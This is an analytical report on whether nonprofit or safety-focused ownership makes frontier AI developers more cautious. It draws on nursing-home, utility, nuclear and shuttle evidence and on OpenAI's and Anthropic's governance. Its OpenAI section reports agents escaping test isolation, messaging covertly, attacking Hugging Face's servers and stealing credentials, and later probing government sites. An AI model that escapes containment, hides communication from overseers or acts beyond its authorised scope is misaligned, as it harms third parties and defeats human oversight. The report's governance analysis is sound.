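A simple before-and-after comparison with other for-profit homes put the increase in mortality after a takeover at about 2%. This understated the increase because the homes took healthier patients after a takeover. When Gupta and colleagues used distance to allow for changes in who was admitted, the estimate rose to 11%. About one patient in six died during the stay or in the next 90 days, so this means nearly two more deaths for every hundred patients. Nursing assistants' hours fell by 3%, and interest payments more than tripled.

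Gupta and colleagues left nonprofits out, so their study compares homes under strong profit pressure with homes under weaker profit pressure. They also can't rule out that private-equity firms chose homes that would respond unusually badly to a takeover. A smaller study of five chains in Ohio found little evidence of decline, though it didn't examine deaths. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta found that private equity increased nurse availability where homes faced strong local competition and reduced it elsewhere. Competition seems to have restrained those owners, whereas in the AI race models it made developers less careful.

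### Government operators

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) found that public facilities in the United States were less likely than private ones to comply with the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act, although government bodies have no shareholders. The data covered over 3,000 power plants and over 1,000 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and over 4,200 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, according to Indiana University's summary, *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*.

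| Facilities | Outcome | Public compared with private |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals | Out of compliance with the Clean Air Act | 9% more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals | High-priority violations | 20% more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals that broke the rules | Punitive sanction | 1% less likely |
| Power plants and hospitals that broke the rules | Fine | 20% less likely |
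| Water utilities | Health violations | 14% more |
| Water utilities | Monitoring violations | 29% more likely |
| Water utilities that broke the rules | Formal enforcement action | 3% less likely |

One reason is that regulators are more lenient with other public bodies. A public utility's fines are paid by the people the regulator is supposed to protect, and no regulator can credibly threaten to close a town's only water supply. Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, add that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly threaten to put the US Navy out of business.

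Obeying the rules is also politically harder for a public manager. If every power company has to install the same equipment, each can pass the cost on to its customers. But a public utility may need approval for higher charges from politicians, whom its customers can vote out. Apart from fines, public and private operators face similar punishments, so the difficulty of raising money may explain more of the gap than lenient regulators do.

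This evidence is observational too. Konisky and Teodoro compared similar facilities, but the public plants may be older or serve poorer areas in ways the data don't capture. Konisky also warned against treating the findings as a simple argument for privatisation, which can bring other problems, such as a loss of accountability. The study does show that removing the profit motive doesn't by itself make an operator follow safety rules.

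### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear power is a closer comparison to frontier AI because in both, the worst accident would be rare and enormous. From the late 1990s, about half of America's commercial reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared the new owners would neglect safety.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, measured how safety changed at the reactors that were sold, then subtracted the change at those that stayed with utilities. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes nationwide trends and any lasting differences between the plants, but not the effect of another event that affected only the sold reactors. Hausman found that safety improved after the sales, with fewer malfunctions that forced unplanned changes in power, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions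 and less exposure of workers to radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are uncommon.

Hausman suggests that the new owners had a commercial reason to be careful. A finished reactor is cheap to run, so a shutdown costs its owner a large profit. Better maintenance could therefore improve both safety and earnings. Under the old system, a utility's income depended much less on how well its reactors ran. Another study found that the reactors also produced considerably more electricity after the sales, so the safety improvement didn't come from running them less.

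Lei and Tsai (2019) challenged the result in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. After correcting what they regarded as errors in the data and methods, they found a much smaller effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a comment on their paper in the same journal. The sales seem to have done no visible harm, but they may not have helped much either.

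The study is also less relevant to nonprofits than it appears. Most of the utilities that sold reactors were themselves investor-owned, so Hausman mainly compared companies that faced market prices with companies that didn't.

Hausman cautions that nobody can directly measure the risk of a meltdown, so the study had to assume that it rises and falls with the number of lesser incidents. Hausman also warns that owners would not pay the full cost of a catastrophe, because the law limits their liability, and that the commercial incentive for safety depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant. That incentive may disappear when a plant is about to close anyway and has few future profits to protect.

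### The space shuttle

NASA had no shareholders, but schedule pressure contributed to both of its fatal space shuttle accidents. *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because cold weather had stiffened a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets. The presidential commission chaired by William Rogers found that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised the night before against launching. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The commission concluded that the managers did so to accommodate a major customer. It also described how NASA's plan to reach 24 flights a year had strained its staff and its supply of spare parts. The profit motive therefore played a part at Thiokol, but the pressure to launch came from a government agency.

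*Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing another seven people. A piece of foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers were under pressure to meet a February 2004 deadline for an important stage of the International Space Station. During the flight, engineers asked for images of the wing to check for damage, but managers did not obtain them. The board considered NASA's organisational culture as much a cause of the accident as the foam.

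NASA faced some competition before *Challenger*, since the shuttle and Europe's Ariane rocket were competing to launch commercial satellites in the 1980s. The deadline before *Columbia* came more from promises to the White House and Congress, which were losing patience with the space station's delays and rising costs. A public AI laboratory might face similar political pressure even without private owners or serious rivals. But two accidents can't show that NASA was less careful than a company would have been, since no company was then flying its own crews into orbit.

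### What carries over to AI

The clearest similarity between nursing homes and AI developers is that outsiders can't easily see the quality of the work. A family can't tell whether a nurse checked on a resident at 3 a.m., and the public can't easily tell how hard a developer tried to find dangerous abilities in a model. The Swedish results suggest that a profit-driven developer would run many cheap tests that outsiders can count and save money on slower work that they can't see. If so, a long list of published tests would be weak evidence of caution. The number of people working on safety, and how long they get before a release, would be better evidence.

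AI developers' costs differ from nursing homes', though. Nursing staff account for about half of an American nursing home's operating costs, so employing fewer of them is an obvious way to make more money. Frontier developers spend enormous sums on computing and would save relatively little by dismissing their safety teams. They have more to gain from spending less time on precautions. The nursing-home studies are evidence about profit, but they provide very little evidence about that temptation, because a home that opens a month late doesn't lose its market to a faster rival. Hardly any of this research tests the effect of racing.

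Charities also have an advantage in nursing care that a frontier AI developer would find hard to reproduce. Ronald and colleagues suggest that tax breaks, volunteers and donated equipment may partly explain why nonprofits provide better care. Donations on that scale would pay for a tiny fraction of a frontier developer's computing. A nonprofit that had to raise the rest from customers or lenders would resemble the Swedish nonprofits that bid against companies. Winblad and colleagues couldn't distinguish those nonprofits' results from their competitors'.

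The reactor study's result depends on strong oversight, which AI developers mostly don't face, and on unsafe operation being expensive for the owner. A reactor with a fault stops earning money, but an AI company can keep collecting subscription fees for a model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers.

All these studies count more common problems, such as pressure ulcers, fires and broken rules, because catastrophes are too rare to compare. An operator could do well on these measures and still be exposed to a much worse failure. The space shuttle completed 24 missions before the *Challenger* disaster. Seals had been damaged on some of those missions, and foam had struck the shuttle on many flights before *Columbia*'s final flight, but managers came to regard both problems as acceptable because the crews had returned safely. A few years without a serious AI accident could mislead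 AI developers in the same way, whoever owns them.

Harm in nursing homes falls mostly on the residents, whereas the worst harms from AI would fall largely on people who have no dealings with the developer. The closest comparison in this evidence is air pollution, which also affects outsiders, and public plants did worse on it than private ones. The study didn't separate nonprofits from companies, so it doesn't show whether nonprofits are more careful to avoid harming outsiders.

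An operator's behaviour also depends on which kind of operator dominates its region. Ronald and colleagues report that where most care homes are nonprofit or public, quality is generally better even in the for-profit ones. Where companies dominate, some nonprofits behave more like businesses and put revenue ahead of care. A new nonprofit developing frontier AI would be in the second situation, because all five leading developers have shareholders.

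The differences between types of owner are also small compared with the differences among nursing homes that have the same type of owner. Researchers can detect a gap of 10% across thousands of homes, but not across five AI developers. For any one developer, a change of chief executive could easily matter more than its legal form.

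## Did nonprofit control make OpenAI more cautious?

A nonprofit has controlled OpenAI since 2015, so OpenAI is the longest test of nonprofit control at the frontier. That control has had some effect. A committee of the nonprofit's board has twice formally asked the company to delay models, and the company didn't resist. But the board lost its only open fight with the chief executive. As far as outsiders can tell, the company's managers rather than the board decided on the large pauses of 2026, after OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company's servers.

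### Why a charity needed billions

OpenAI's founders thought a nonprofit was the most trustworthy structure for building AGI, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Google owned the leading laboratory when OpenAI was founded, and the founders wanted an alternative that wasn't run for profit.

The plan became much more expensive around 2017. OpenAI later explained in an essay that its researchers kept getting better results from more computing power. They concluded that they needed far more of it than planned, because they saw no other way to stay at the frontier and influence AGI's effect on the world. OpenAI had no shareholders at the time, but its charitable mission had already made it race-driven in an important sense.

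In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI tried to limit this race by promising to stop competing with any safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years. It has never acted on the promise, but it may soon have to consider doing so if its leaders' forecasts are right. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, notes that Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. The coalition has asked the company what it has done to prepare to keep its promise.

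In 2019 OpenAI created a capped-profit company, which let it sell stakes to investors and offer them to staff. OpenAI's leaders also came to believe that releasing AI early and widely was the safest course, because people would get used to it and find its flaws. Both the mission, as they saw it, and the need for revenue now gave them reason to release products.

### The board's fight with Altman

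On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors could not stop the dismissal because they had no vote. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

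The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but no way to keep the laboratory running without him. Many employees were loyal to him, and they also had money at stake because a planned sale of staff shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Profit could therefore influence the outcome through the employees, even though the investors had no seats on the board.

The episode is better evidence about control than about caution, because the two sides weren't fighting over a particular model or release. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, concluded that a breakdown in trust had led to it, not a concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If that is true, the board could hardly have supervised safety,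 regardless of its voting power.

Six months later, two leaders of OpenAI's team on the long-term dangers of AI resigned. One, Jan Leike, complained that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", Axios reported. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that safety work had to keep up with each new model and that they were willing to delay releases. OpenAI broke up the team and said it had spread its work across the company.

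The board formed a Safety and Security Committee the same month. At first the committee only made recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member. He left the committee in September 2024, when the board gave it more authority.

### The 2025 memorandum

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. It argued that investors putting in large sums wanted ordinary shares. OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. In May 2025 it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain called the final version a substantial improvement on the original plan but still contrary to the charitable mission.

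The terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced similar terms. The table lists the main promises and what outsiders knew about them in autumn 2026.

| What OpenAI agreed | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
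| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | In force |
| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | In the company's charter, but critics doubt that directors follow it |
| The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security | OpenAI has not published the contract |
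| The committee can require precautions, including halting a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow | The committee had formally requested two delays by May |
| Within a year, a second director joins the committee's chair in serving only on the Foundation's board | Paul Christiano joined on 9 September |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs | No public sign of any staff for overseeing the company |

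The Foundation controls OpenAI through its Class N shares, which no one else holds, not through its 26% stake. These shares let it choose the board even if it loses every vote among ordinary shareholders. The Foundation's directors can choose to give up the Class N shares if they first give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice of a change in control.

The memorandum's strongest protection against the profit motive is its rule that directors consider only the mission, but this rule protects much less against racing. A director who believes that humanity will be worse off if a less careful rival gets to AGI first can vote to move faster and still be considering only the mission. OpenAI gave much the same reason for seeking more computing power in 2017.

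It is also unclear whether the committee can stop a particular training run. The memorandum mentions its authority to halt releases, but its examples don't include halting training. The committee's right to approve safety practices in "model development and deployment" could well extend to training, but only the unpublished contract would show whether it can stop a run. This matters because the worst incident of 2026 involved models that OpenAI was still testing.

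Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum and suggests it was timed for public relations. But he is a serious choice who has spent much of his career on AI safety and once led OpenAI's research on making language models do what people intend. He also joined about six weeks before the deadline. However, he and Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, have two of the 11 votes, so they would need the support of four directors who sit on both boards to win a contested vote.

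Some directors have further reasons to want the company to grow. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are large OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. *OpenAI Report Card* points to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares. OpenAI can argue that it meets the promise of an independent majority in the narrow sense that Altman is the only director it employs. The memorandum lets the company's board decide which outside interests compromise a director's judgement.

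The Foundation has been slow to build its own organisation. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. During the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation as a grantmaking organisation and the company as the part that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain objects that this description leaves out the oversight the Foundation had promised. The objection seems fair, because part-time directors without staff have to rely on the company for nearly everything they know about its models.

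Kolter's testimony at the same trial is the best evidence in the Foundation's favour. He said that his committee had formally requested a delay twice, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. He didn't say which models were delayed or for how long. It is also unclear whether the requests came before or after the restructuring. Still, these are actual delays, and they came from the part of OpenAI that has no duty to investors.

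### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Not For Private Gain compiled a timeline from OpenAI's disclosures, press reports and an outside investigation.

In May, models in training found a way to reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed that agents working on separate tasks, in environments meant to isolate them, were exchanging messages on an improvised message board. The team didn't understand what this meant. On 27 June, the company's responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation of hacking ability but advised that nobody needed to stop it. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it, accidentally wiping the message board, and restarted the evaluations three days later.

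The agents got back online and spent a weekend attacking Hugging Face. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, running code on the company's servers, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to the police.

OpenAI therefore had several chances to stop the evaluation and didn't take them. It had tools for monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but wasn't using them on these evaluations. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had concentrated its monitoring on the uses and training runs it considered riskiest. That may have been sensible in general, but tests of hacking ability were also an obvious place to use monitoring.

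OpenAI later tested the safeguards on its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the attack. If so, the company was more careful with the models it sold than with those it was testing. The Foundation's committee may also have paid more attention to released models, since its best-known power is over releases. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

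OpenAI's nonprofit parent clearly didn't prevent a serious containment failure, but that doesn't mean it made one more likely. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that Anthropic and Meta, neither of which is controlled by a nonprofit, reported that their models had also escaped test environments. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case arguably the worst.

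### Who ordered the pauses?

OpenAI held back work at least five times between July and September.

| Announced or reported in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Internal access to a model trained for long tasks | New kinds of failure that its tests had missed |
| 7 August | Internal work on a model called Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules | Astra might be able to carry out very advanced cyberattacks |
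| 18 August | Two weeks of training on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities |
| Late September | Training of its latest models | Agents had probed government websites |
| Late September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |

OpenAI described the first two in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) and *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In August it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The September pause was the company's second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

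The public evidence suggests that the company's managers made the August decisions. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reported that Altman explained the pause as part of OpenAI's commitment to step in when its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to make them safe. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Brockman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also announced it. OpenAI's posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September don't mention the Foundation or its committee.

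The committee might have asked for the pauses privately. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee the investigation into the attack, but discloses little else about the committee's work. Managers might also have acted early because they expected the committee to block a release otherwise. That would be an effect of nonprofit control that outsiders couldn't see.

A comparison with Anthropic makes this explanation less convincing. Both companies were slowing some releases and giving models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), though only OpenAI had announced a training pause of this kind. Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented behaviour that might require one. OpenAI also had business reasons to pause. Its agents had just attacked another company, and a second attack could have led to lawsuits, new regulation and the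 loss of large customers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profit-maximising firms hold back for similar reasons when the danger is high enough.

These decisions count as caution under the definition used here, whoever made them, because OpenAI accepted delays that put it at a disadvantage. It was trying to catch up with Anthropic for much of 2026, and the race experiment described earlier found that people took more risks when they were behind. OpenAI wrote that the new security rules had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. By comparison, experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) said the computing used to investigate the attack probably cost only $4 million to $15 million.

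The pauses were also short and partial. Smaller training runs and product work continued in August, and OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month.

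According to Not For Private Gain, the framework had set a stricter rule, requiring OpenAI to stop developing a model once it reached the Critical level, and OpenAI had promised to revise the framework before any model got that far. The company hadn't published the revision when it restarted the run or when it announced Astra's rating. The coalition complains that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards when it already needed them.

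OpenAI replied that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release under the framework, and that it would update the document. It also published results from its own tests. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. But weeks later OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over the same kind of behaviour, so the improvement may not carry over from one model to the next.

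The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest single piece of evidence that OpenAI was cautious. The August pauses delayed models it still expected to sell, but this time it gave up a planned release. OpenAI was still competing, though, since its latest model by early December was GPT-6.2.

### The mission, the safety teams and the dismissals

*OpenAI Report Card* treats the removal of "safely" from the mission in OpenAI's tax form as part of the restructuring. But the memorandum ties OpenAI to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which a tax form can't amend. Not For Private Gain, which is critical of the company, found that OpenAI had kept its promise to leave the mission unchanged. In August 2026 OpenAI gave its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", again without the word "safely", and described research on keeping AI systems under control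 as central to that mission. The wording matters less than whether directors treat an unsafe system as one that fails to benefit humanity.

The Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which worked out whether new models could cause catastrophes and how to contain them. OpenAI told The Next Web that it had not disbanded the team, and that the leaders responsible for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that the two accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks. Nobody appears to have lost their job.

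The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a team. Specialists inside other groups may find problems sooner, but they may also find it harder to tell a product manager to wait. *OpenAI Report Card* dates the change to just before the Hugging Face attack, which would make it a possible cause, but the Financial Times' dates put the change a couple of weeks after the attack.

In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked on keeping models' chains of thought readable enough to monitor. Korbak had also been the main technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems and that had helped investigate the attack.

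Korbak, Wang and Balesni give their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other advisory groups. They deny leaking a story about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak and Balesni write that they dealt with outside organisations as part of their jobs and under the rules at the time. Wang says that she had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three wanted OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company, and to set out clearly how staff may talk to those assessors.

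According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, Korbak later wrote that OpenAI had told him only verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor models.

OpenAI denied this the day after the researchers published their letter. It said, in a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they described. It also said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reported that the company agreed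 with the researchers that keeping models monitorable needed a commitment from the whole industry.

OpenAI hasn't published the findings of its investigation, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Most companies would dismiss people for a serious breach of confidentiality. But the remaining safety staff can't see the evidence either, and some may decide that talking to an outside investigator isn't worth the risk. The dismissals could make OpenAI less cautious even if it had good grounds for them. The researchers had written to the committee responsible for safety, but the company's research leaders gave the public answer.

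### The lawsuit and the stock market

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and donated to it, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and the company of abandoning the charitable purpose he had funded. The case went to trial in federal court in California in the spring of 2026. It has not undone the restructuring. Not For Private Gain found in September that the company's charter was unchanged and the Foundation still held its Class N shares. As evidence about caution, the trial was mainly valuable for the testimony from Kolter and Taylor, because OpenAI had disclosed so little about the Foundation's oversight.

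The states can hold OpenAI to its promises more directly. California's attorney general can take disputes over the memorandum to court in San Francisco, and his office is investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The company must also publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain wants the first report to disclose when the committee has used its powers and what it knew before the attack.

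OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. On 8 June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially filed the paperwork, saying it expected the news to leak (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever*, 2026). Brockman said in November that OpenAI would list when it felt the time was right (Ryan, *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*). By early December it was planning to list in 2027 but had set no date.

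OpenAI's finances give it reasons to hurry. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. The story attributes this largely to the weak reception of GPT-6.2. OpenAI has also committed to spending about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade.

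Going public would not necessarily end the Foundation's control. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to create new shares that can vote for directors, so it could sell shares without that right to the public. The rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding on safety would also still apply. But most decisions that affect caution never reach the board, including how many people work on monitoring and how long they get for a test. According to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), Brockman wrote in a memo to staff on 3 December that most projects should aim to show results within about six months, because OpenAI was going to be a public company and its business figures would face closer scrutiny.

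## Can a for-profit company be built to put safety first?

Unlike OpenAI, which began as a charity and added a company, DeepMind and Anthropic began as companies and later tried to keep investors from deciding how they developed AI. DeepMind tried after Google bought it, and failed. Anthropic set up its protections early, and its investors still have almost no say after the largest initial public offering on record. But most of the power went to its founders, and the independent trust meant to oversee them would probably lose an open conflict with them.

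### DeepMind inside Google

When Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly secured promises that Google would not use their technology for military purposes and would set up an ethics board. Google never published the board's membership. The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, but Google ended the talks in spring 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported that May that the founders had wanted a structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and the combined group now builds the Gemini models that Google sells.

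DeepMind had little bargaining power by then, because Google owned it, covered its losses and supplied its computers. The founders could only ask for what they wanted or leave. The restriction on military work also weakened in February 2025, when Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons from its published principles. An independent DeepMind could have refused such work, though it might not have been any more cautious overall.

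### A trust that elects directors

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and made it a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form doesn't make directors answerable to the public or give them any incentive to side with it. Anthropic therefore created a trust with one special share, which lets the trust elect directors but gives it no claim on profits. The trust's role was meant to grow over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

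The trust has five members, who serve one-year terms. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, chairs it. The others Anthropic has announced are Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, an experimental physicist. Stubbs joined in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

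When Bernanke joined in July, Anthropic (2026) emphasised that trustees own none of its shares. The five trustees are supposed to bring expertise in AI safety and other fields, but none is known mainly for safety work. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. If Anthropic's managers and safety researchers disagreed about whether a test was good enough, the trustees would probably need someone else to tell them who was right.

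The table shows who can make the main decisions now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly.

| Decision | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Choose new trustees | The sitting trustees, in consultation with Anthropic |
| Elect three of the seven directors | The trust alone |
| Elect a fourth director | The trust, with the consent of the board's nominating committee |
| Elect the other three directors | Shareholders, among whom the founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes |
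| Dismiss the chief executive | The board |
| Dissolve the trust | All seven founders together with a majority of voting shareholders |

The trust shares the choice of the fourth director, though news reports often say it chooses all four. Anthropic has used an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). She therefore helps choose a director who would supervise her and the other executives.

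The trust has also been slow to use the power it has. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, analyzes the company's charter as it stood before the share sale. At that time the trust could elect four directors outright, but one of its seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, and the trust still hadn't filled it on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could normally break a tie. The trust's directors therefore had no majority all summer, when Anthropic was dealing with break-ins by its own models.

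### Could the trust win a fight?

NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) describes how the founders and shareholders could dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a dispute over whether to hold back a model for more tests, the founders and employees could together neutralise the trustees. Mowshowitz also concludes from Anthropic's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders get special shares that let them vote only on certain matters. Mowshowitz says the number of votes each employee gets depends almost entirely on how many ordinary shares they have pledged to charity.

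The unanimity requirement protects the trust, because a single founder who sided with the trustees could save it. But the founders left OpenAI together and chose each other as partners, so all seven might well take the same side in a dispute between the trustees and management. The employees would then decide the outcome, as they did when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman.

The trust should become stronger when the founders leave. If, for 90 days in a row, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds their special share, a 450-day transition begins, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The founders' and employees' special shares then disappear. Mowshowitz expects this to happen long after Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. If so, the trust will be weakest during the years it was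 created for.

Outsiders know more about the trust's powers than about how it uses them. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, calls the trust opaque and reports that it can stop company decisions. In the earlier charter, loops found a weaker power. Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, but the trust would presumably have had to object through its directors.

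In October, loops complained that neither the trust's founding agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public. The voting agreement could limit which directors the trust can choose. The listing did make public the rule for dissolving the trust, which loops had had to guess.

Delaware requires public benefit corporations to report to shareholders only every other year and lets them keep the report private, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*. Anthropic goes further than the law requires. It has promised a public report every year, and its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary by the trust. But no publicly known decision has depended on the trust overruling management, so the argument for the trust depends on what it might do.

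Denying shareholders control also has a drawback for safety. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, objected that the founders' control of Anthropic leaves shareholders no way to hold it to account. Some investors, such as public pension funds, might want Anthropic to be more careful than its founders do, but they have no more power than investors who want it to hurry.

### Pressure without votes

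Anthropic priced its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 on 19 November 2026. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting employees' options and similar claims, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

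Investors can put pressure on a company without electing its directors. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic delayed a model and missed a target, it could lose access to money it needs for computing, which would put pressure on its board even though Google has no votes.

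The founders and employees also have a lot of money at stake. NPR puts each founder's holding at more than $20 billion and the employees' combined holdings at an estimated $232 billion. A delay that cut the share price by a tenth would cost the employees about $23 billion on paper. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces their personal interest in a high share price, but their charities will still get more if the price goes up.

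Anthropic is committing 5% of its shares to a fund for public purposes, and its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). At the offer price, the first 5% would be worth between $55 billion and $75 billion. This is a very large gift if the money reaches the public, but Anthropic owns the fund outright, so the fund can't act as an independent check on the company. Like the OpenAI Foundation's endowment, the fund also gives people who care about the public a reason to want the company to grow.

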